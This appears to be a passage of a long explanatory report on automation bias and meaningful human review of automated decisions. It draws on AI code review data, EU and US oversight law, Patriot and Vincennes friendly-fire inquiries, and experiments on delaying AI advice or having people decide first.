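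Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published evidence. The 20-second figure is a source's recollection, not a measurement from computer logs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This makes independent checks more important but does not show how long the checks took.

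### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies keep better records of review. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before the change is merged into the company's code. When AI writes the change, the reviewer is in much the same position as someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The target applied to writing code, but it also created more work for reviewers.

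| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This pattern is consistent with the arithmetic at the start of this section if reviewers can examine only a limited number of changes closely and must approve the rest without doing so. If the percentages in the table refer to the same months as the totals, about nine times as many pull requests went without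 any human review as before.

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next two weeks. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse.

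These measures are weak evidence of how well people reviewed the code. A careless reviewer merges good and bad changes alike, so the merge rate can stay high as review gets worse. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. Slow-growing problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, may not appear within two weeks. But the automated reviewers may have caught enough faults to make up for the missing human reviews. The company could have found out only by searching merged changes for defects.

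The decline in review also does not show that people trusted AI-written code too much. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive human review. The AI-labelled changes also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review. Reviewers seem to have been short of time for all kinds of changes, and may even have reviewed the AI-written ones more closely.

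*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar fall in attention in a larger dataset, which covered 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for the others. Some of this fall could be because changes became longer without needing more discussion. The figures also do not show how reviewers' workloads affected the number of changes they rejected.

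### What the law requires of a human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

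In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore apply even when the lender signs the final refusal. The article also covers simple software, so it would not matter whether a system like PxDx counts as AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and can disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect that month, had postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed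 uses, including many in welfare and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary, even if the insurer uses software to review the request. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which applies from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

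None of these laws sets a minimum review time. A minimum would be easy to enforce, but reviewers could meet it by leaving a file open, and it would waste time on simple cases. Regulators can still use time as evidence. If the law requires reviewers to consider the patient's record, and their caseload leaves less time per case than it takes to open one, the organisation cannot be meeting the requirement in most cases. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors would struggle to comply with state law if they were rubber-stamping the software's output.

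### Distinguishing quick review from rubber-stamping

A low override rate does not by itself show that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that the system is right 99 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches every mistake, or that the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches only one mistake in ten.

A short average review time can also be misleading. An average of 20 seconds could mean that, in every 100 cases, a reviewer spends 5 seconds on each of 95 and just over five minutes on each of the other five. If those five are the doubtful ones, this may be a good use of time. Reviewers may also work quickly because the cases are easy. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes written by AI agents were merged faster on average than those written by people, and suggests that the agents'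 changes may be narrower and quicker to assess.

Missing reviews are harder to explain this way. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI in the open-source projects it studied were closed without an explicit review, though someone may have read the code without recording it. The evidence is strongest when the average review time is too short for a real check, as in the reported PxDx figures. Such an average shows that most cases went unchecked, but not how many decisions were wrong.

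Computer logs could record whether reviewers opened the evidence and how long they spent on each case. An organisation could also plant known mistakes among the ordinary cases. If it planted 50, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent would find about 30, while one who catches 5 per cent would find two or three. Assigning similar cases at random to reviewers with light and heavy workloads would show whether a quota reduces overrides. Someone would still have to judge whether the overrides were correct, because busy reviewers might be making fewer wrong ones as well as fewer right ones.

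To find out how many decisions were wrong, independent experts could re-examine a random sample without seeing the original outcome. If they found that 10 per cent of 400 PxDx denials were wrong, the true share would probably lie between 7 and 13 per cent. At 15 minutes per claim, the review would take 100 hours, about as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 denials.

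## How do short engagement times affect operators in air and missile defence?

In air and missile defence, the time for a decision depends on how far away radar detects an object and how fast it is approaching, so crews cannot simply take longer to decide. Crews working to such deadlines have shot at their own side's aircraft and at an airliner. The official inquiries describe in detail what the crews saw and what they could have checked. But each inquiry covers one event with many causes, so it cannot isolate the effect of time pressure as an experiment could.

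### From detection to firing

An engagement has five steps. Radar detects an object, and a computer tracks its position, speed and height. Software or an operator classifies it, for example as a friendly aircraft or a ballistic missile. A person or the system then decides whether to fire, and a launcher fires. Crews also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. A missing answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment won't answer.

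The time available is roughly

(range at detection − range at which the crew must fire) / closing speed.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the cruiser USS Vincennes detected an aircraft 47 nautical miles away, closing at 5 to 6 miles a minute. When the aircraft was about 10 miles away, the ship's captain had to decide whether to fire. The table applies the same distances to faster targets.

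| Closing speed | From 47 miles to 10 | From 20 miles to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 360 knots, about the speed of that aircraft | 6 min 10 s | 1 min 40 s |
| 550 knots, a fast interception by an Iranian F-14 fighter | 4 min 2 s | 1 min 5 s |
| 1,500 knots, an invented missile | 1 min 29 s | 24 s |

The last column shows the time left if the crew notices the object late. The interceptor also needs time to reach its target, so the crew must fire at a fast target while it is further away, which shortens the available time further.

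The person who decides whether to fire gets only part of the engagement time. On the Vincennes, 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision, and General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide.

### Firing on approval and firing unless vetoed

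John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air-defence system for decades. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The difference matters most when a crew runs out of time. In a hypothetical example, the system classifies 20 tracks as missiles, but four are friendly aircraft. The crew has time to check eight of the missiles and two of the aircraft, and judges all ten correctly.

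| What happens to unchecked tracks | Missiles engaged | Missiles let through | Friendly aircraft engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval mode: the crew holds fire | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Approval mode: the crew approves anyway | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Veto mode: the system fires | 16 | 0 | 2 |

If a crew approves an engagement whenever it runs out of time, the results are the same as with a system that fires unless vetoed. Requiring the crew's approval therefore protects friendly aircraft only if the crew is willing to hold fire when unsure.

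Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised operators not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile was too complex and fast for an operator to handle each step. Hawley argues that the Army's apparent success then led it to trust the automatic mode too much.

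### The Tornado and the one-minute decision

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its radar display. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards the crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired.

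The crew's IFF query was a weak check on the classification. The software had already used the lack of an IFF response to classify the track, so a second failure to respond added almost no information.

Better checks existed, but the crew could not make most of them. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. As a result, the crew lacked a full picture of which aircraft were nearby.

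The crew could have waited, and the British inquiry concluded that the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would have given the crew new evidence, whereas in the luggage experiments it only gave people a longer look at the same image. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

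The American investigation put more emphasis on the aircraft's equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes. It also blamed the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

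### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false report to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status. Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the first available launcher would then fire automatically. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

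US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. The reports made all three more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

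Neither account gives the crews' decision time, and the two accounts imply different failures. If Hawley is right, commanders had built in a delay for checking, but the director ended it by accident. In Central Command's version, people decided to fire because several reports agreed. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the reports are independent. If two batteries each mistake one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, both will be wrong about one aircraft in a million if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong about one in 1,000 if the same fault misleads them.

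The two accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Training, equipment and doctrine

The table sorts the main failures by kind, using Hawley's account for the F/A-18.

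| Kind of failure | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Interference produced a false missile track |
| Identification and communication equipment | The aircraft's IFF had failed, the battery lacked one set of codes, and its communications equipment had not arrived | – |
| Training | Crews practised little with false alarms | The director did not know or forgot what making launchers ready would do |
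| Doctrine | Rules let the crew fire in self-defence on a mistaken classification | Standby launchers were the only barrier to automatic firing |

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defence, found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that air-defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

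When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even a very accurate classifier produces a worrying share of false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would have made about two mistakes in 41,000 sorties. Added to the nine engagements of real missiles, those two mistakes would match the actual record of two wrong engagements out of 11.

If 9 in 11 of the system's classifications are right, and shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, crews do better by checking the classifications than by deferring to them only if they are more than 4.5 times as likely to hold fire on a friendly aircraft as on a missile. If letting a missile through is ten times as bad, the required ratio rises to 45. These figures are rough, because 11 engagements are too few for a reliable rate and exclude any alarms that crews rejected. The 9-in-11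 rate also combines two kinds of alarm. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado.

The crews had little reason to expect such mistakes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach operator training. Crews practised fixed drills instead of judging unclear cases, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

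Hawley attributes the losses partly to automation bias, but he blames earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders more than he blames the crews. Time pressure made it harder to correct a wrong classification, but people who have learned to trust a system completely may not question it even when they have time.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing about 290 people. Like the Tornado, the airliner was harmless, but in this case the ship's radar had recorded its flight correctly.

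The ship detected the airliner at about 06:47 GMT. Around 06:50, an IFF reading suggested that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The operator had left the IFF equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas instead of moving it to follow the airliner, so the reading may have come from a military aircraft there. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. The captain had planned to fire when it was 20 miles away, but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was descending, which suggested an attack. The captain ordered the missiles fired at 06:54:05.

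The ship's data recordings show that the airliner climbed throughout its flight and was at about 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. Crist noted that the sailor's console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the reports without looking at his console either. He later said he had reacted to people he considered reliable.

Crist drew on a medical team's idea of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way rejects information that doesn't fit. The ship's Aegis combat system was not designed to identify aircraft types and had not recommended firing. The crew therefore erred by ignoring correct information from an aid rather than by following a wrong recommendation.

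Lack of time does not fully explain the missed check. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and reading the altitude from a console would have taken only a moment. But the captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and he was concentrating on the gunboats. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a commander cannot double-check every report in battle and must rely on the crew.

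Crowe and Crist also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was still approaching, had ignored the warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. If Crowe is right, correcting the altitude would not have saved the airliner, because the captain would have needed positive evidence that it was civilian.

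*The Fog of War*, a later account from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, complicates the explanation by attributing the mistake partly to confusion over track numbers. According to this account, the captain asked about the airliner using an old track number, which the computer had since given to a US Navy jet. He was told that the track was descending, which was true of the jet but not the airliner. The system still held the airliner's correct altitude.

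The same history describes a milder form of deference on a nearby ship, USS Sides. Its captain judged the aircraft was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed the cruiser's better radar gave its crew a clearer picture.

### The Gettysburg in 2024

On 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew ejected, and another narrowly missed the second. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

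According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), IFF and the data link connecting ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. The link was down for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators found that the crew had wrongly expected IFF and the data link to be working.

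The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the crew did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return. The jets also came back during a shift change, while a helicopter landing was reducing the ship's radar coverage. Task & Purpose reports that the investigation called the incident preventable and found that physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the crew's understanding of events.

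A quick check is of little use if the equipment it depends on has failed and nobody knows. The Tornado's crew did not know that its IFF had failed, and the Gettysburg's crew thought its own systems were working. People also did not use all the time they had. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. By then it was too late for the first jet, but such an order could have prevented further launches.

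### Strike decisions in 4 or 15 seconds

The engineer Mary Cummings argued in 2004 that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer offers a solution, and that time-critical work can make this worse. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested a similar idea with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack, with either 15 or 4 seconds per scenario. They did this both with and without AI advice, which appeared after they reviewed the scenario and before they decided.

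Participants attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60 per cent of those that posed a moral dilemma, where attacking could harm civilians but holding back could endanger allied troops. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often people attacked.

Hurried participants may still have relied on the AI more than others did, because reliance can change without changing how often people attack. If the AI recommends attacking in half of the dilemmas, someone who follows its recommendations at random will attack in half of them, whether they follow 60 or 90 per cent. The clear-cut scenarios could provide little evidence, because participants already made the same choice nearly every time. The published statistics also suggest that the analysis of attacks included only about 28 of the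 36 participants.

The experiment did find small drops in how responsible participants felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. Average ratings fell from 75 to 69 with AI advice, and from 73 to 71 when participants had 4 seconds instead of 15. Salatino and colleagues link the effect of the shorter limit to overreliance, but people may simply feel less responsible for decisions they had to rush.

A laboratory version of the Tornado decision would provide better evidence. Researchers could give trained operators either 15 or 60 seconds to judge each track after a system had classified it, with most of the classifications correct. They could count how often the operators fired on misclassified aircraft and how often they held fire on real missiles. Varying how quickly new radar data arrived would show whether the extra time helped by allowing more thought or by providing more evidence.

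### The case for automatic engagement

Some attacks leave too little time to approve each engagement individually. Suppose 12 missiles arrive together and a crew has one minute to respond. If each approval takes 10 seconds, with no time spent on checking, the crew can approve only six engagements. Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot but accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. He warns that operators who distrust the system can also do harm by interfering too much.

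Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 supports this view. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful engagements and one probable success, with no damage or deaths from the incoming missiles. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get authorisation, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against an attack.

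The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons that choose their own targets normally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems from this approval if they defend crewed ships and bases against objects such as incoming missiles, when the attack is time-critical or too large for people to handle.

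This argument applies when an approaching weapon sets the deadline. It does not justify the 20-second reviews that Israeli intelligence sources described for Lavender, since nobody has said that an incoming weapon set that limit.

### The case that human approval is nominal

Short deadlines can also make human control meaningless. Hawley argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that organisations may claim human control when they have little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but its training and lack of information gave it little reason to do so.

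Better training may not be enough. After 2003, the Army added incidents like these to its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes happened in later tests, particularly when crews faced unfamiliar situations. Operators may wait all day and then have one minute to make a decision, and he doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex system under those conditions.

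These positions are compatible, and Hawley holds both. An operator may have nothing useful to add in the final minute against a salvo of ballistic missiles, but still be able to stop an attack on a single uncertain track. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, partly because it expected Patriot to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. Operators can use that control only if the system shows which tracks are uncertain and gives them something independent to check.

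People can also make some checks before the final minute. The British inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF query during its mission. After reviewing the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm by radio after take-off that its IFF was working, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of any failure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Either the IFF checks or the corridors could have given the Patriot crew better information before the final minute.

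## Does it help to delay the advice or make people decide first?

Most decision aids show the recommendation together with the case, so a hurried user can accept it without looking at anything else. Designers can instead hold the recommendation back. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes the user think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

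Suppose a claims reviewer uses software that recommends whether to pay or deny each claim. When advice comes after an initial answer, the reviewer must enter "pay" or "deny" before seeing the recommendation, and can then change the answer. With a forced wait, the recommendation appears only after the file has been open for, say, 30 seconds. With advice on request, it appears only when the reviewer clicks a button. All three designs give the reviewer a chance to think about the file before seeing the advice, but only the first requires an answer beforehand. In the other two, the reviewer can spend the wait reading email or click the button immediately.

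### Finding the carbohydrates in a meal

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three designs. Participants recruited online had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each photographed meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, so participants could catch the mistake by looking carefully at the photograph.

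The researchers analysed data from 199 people, who each answered 13 questions with each of two designs and had no deadline. Depending on the design, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, after giving their own answer, after pressing a button to request the suggestion, or after a 30-second wait in which they were told that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group had no AI.

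| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both the ingredient and its replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing functions reduced the share of the AI's mistakes that participants accepted from 64 to 48 per cent. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show whether answering first works better than waiting for the advice or asking for it.

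Overall accuracy did not improve, which suggests that participants did worse on the questions where the AI was right. The averages imply that they identified the main source of carbohydrates on about 72 per cent of those questions with immediate advice and 67 per cent with a forcing function. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

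A forcing function may therefore be worthwhile with a poor aid but not with a good one. In this experiment, it led to 19 more correct answers per 100 wrong suggestions and about 5 fewer per 100 right suggestions. At those rates, the effects would cancel out if the aid were right about 79 per cent of the time, and the forcing function would lower accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points if the aid were right 95 per cent of the time. The loss of 5 is a rough estimate, and people might respond differently to a better aid, but the calculation shows why reducing overreliance is not enough reason to recommend a design.

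### Who benefited and who disliked it

In a study by Buçinca and her colleagues, participants rated the forcing functions more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). On average they trusted and liked the forcing functions only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. The researchers still concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They based this largely on correlations, which showed that participants who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. We would expect some of this with any design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its mistakes.

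The researchers also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing functions reduced overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent. In the other half, the fall from 50 to 37 per cent was not statistically significant. This group started lower partly because they more often chose an ingredient that was neither correct nor the AI's.

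This is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than it may seem, because both halves became better at finding the main source of carbohydrates when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 points. Only the half who enjoyed hard thinking became reliably better at getting the whole answer right, and only they trusted and liked the forcing functions less than immediate advice. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a similar pattern in research at Beijing Normal University on 1,000 students who used ChatGPT.

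### Deliberately slow algorithms

The 30-second wait drew on *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which found that slowing an algorithm down could help users judge its accuracy. The paper argued that a fast response suits a word processor but may be the wrong goal for an algorithm that helps someone decide on parole.

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes online and in-person studies with simple visual recognition tasks. When algorithms responded more slowly, participants followed good ones more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

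In seven studies with 1,928 people, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. Slow predictions from humans had the opposite effect. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) summarises the explanation that people take slowness as a sign of effort, but expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so they don't value its extra effort. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who associate longer waits with higher quality may instead trust slow systems too much.

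A wait can therefore change how much people rely on an aid without making them think about the case. If it only makes them more suspicious, they will reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Park's results are more encouraging because participants became better at distinguishing good algorithms from bad ones. An experimenter could reduce the confusion by telling participants that every recommendation appears after a fixed delay, so that they are less likely to take the wait as a sign of how much computing the algorithm did.

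A pause can also come after the advice. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust*, participants whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the recommendation before they could answer. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Participants whose trust was below 5 saw an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice, but this did not reduce underreliance. The two groups differed in trust as well as in when they waited, so the comparison doesn't show that a pause works better after the advice than before it. But people who have already seen the recommendation can use the pause to check it.

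### Later successes and failures

One of the more promising results comes from face matching. In *AI-augmented decision-making in one-to-one face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and Gaube began by testing advice on request. Participants performed about equally well overall whether they had to ask for advice or received it automatically. They agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for advice, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure.

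In a second experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's recommendation only if it disagreed with their answer. They agreed with the AI less often, and the participants and AI together performed better than the AI alone. Buçinca's participants never outperformed the AI alone. Kokje and her colleagues later published the work as *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), with three preregistered experiments.

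Showing only disagreements also saves time. Suppose an officer is right on 77 per cent of face pairs and the system on 92.3 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 270 of 1,000 pairs, so the officer can move on from the other 730. But they will make the same mistake on about 18 pairs, and nothing will prompt the officer to look again. The number would be larger if they found the same faces difficult, as participants did in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. Showing the advice every time would not solve this, because wrong advice can also reinforce a wrong first opinion, as Rosbach and colleagues warn.

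Forcing functions have also failed in settings closer to professional practice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They were especially ineffective for people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing functions may make automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who can stop paying attention when a system interrupts them too often.

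### A chatbot at the start or at the end

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested whether the best time to give people help depends on how long they have, which none of the results above shows. They used 393 participants and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM). Participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the water supply and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits, and participants had to write an essay explaining whether they would accept. They had seven documents, which took different sides and varied in relevance and trustworthiness.

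The chatbot could answer questions about the documents. Participants could use it during the first third of the task, the last third, the whole task, or not at all. About half had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot study with no time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes on average. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

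| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

The effect of access timing depended on the time available (p < 0.001). With 10 minutes, participants who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who had to wait for it. With 30 minutes, those who had to wait did better, but no difference between any two of the four groups was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that delaying help is a poor choice for hurried people than that early help harms people with plenty of time.

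Hurried participants with late access had the chatbot for only the last 3 minutes and 20 seconds, when they also had to finish the essay. Of these participants, 38 per cent said they made little or no use of it. The group as a whole added fewer than one argument on average during that period. They also scored lower than people who had no chatbot, though this difference could be due to chance.

Late access had a clearer benefit when participants had 30 minutes. Those with late access made about as many arguments as those without a chatbot, but their essays were more balanced. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.4, compared with 4.4 without a chatbot. Some participants had asked the chatbot for the pros and cons after writing a one-sided draft.

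Participants who had the chatbot throughout seem to have engaged less with the documents. When they had 30 minutes, they opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without a chatbot. Afterwards they could summarise about two documents from memory instead of three.

The experiment measured essay quality, not overreliance. The chatbot answered questions instead of recommending a decision, and the researchers found no case in testing where it misrepresented a document. Early access might have seemed less useful if the chatbot had made mistakes. The result shows that the best order can change with the time available, but passport officers and baggage screeners get far less than ten minutes, so it doesn't show where the change would occur in their work.

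### What a deadline does to each design

Swaroop and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance involves no time pressure. Delaying the advice or making people decide first could work differently when time spent waiting leaves less for something else.

The most obvious problem with delaying the advice is the forced wait. If a claims reviewer's quota allows 30 seconds per case, a 10-second wait leaves 20 seconds to read the advice and decide, and a 30-second wait leaves none. The wait does no harm if the reviewer would have spent that time reading the file anyway, but on a case that takes five seconds to judge, half of a 10-second wait is wasted. A fixed wait therefore wastes the most time on easy cases, where it is least useful.

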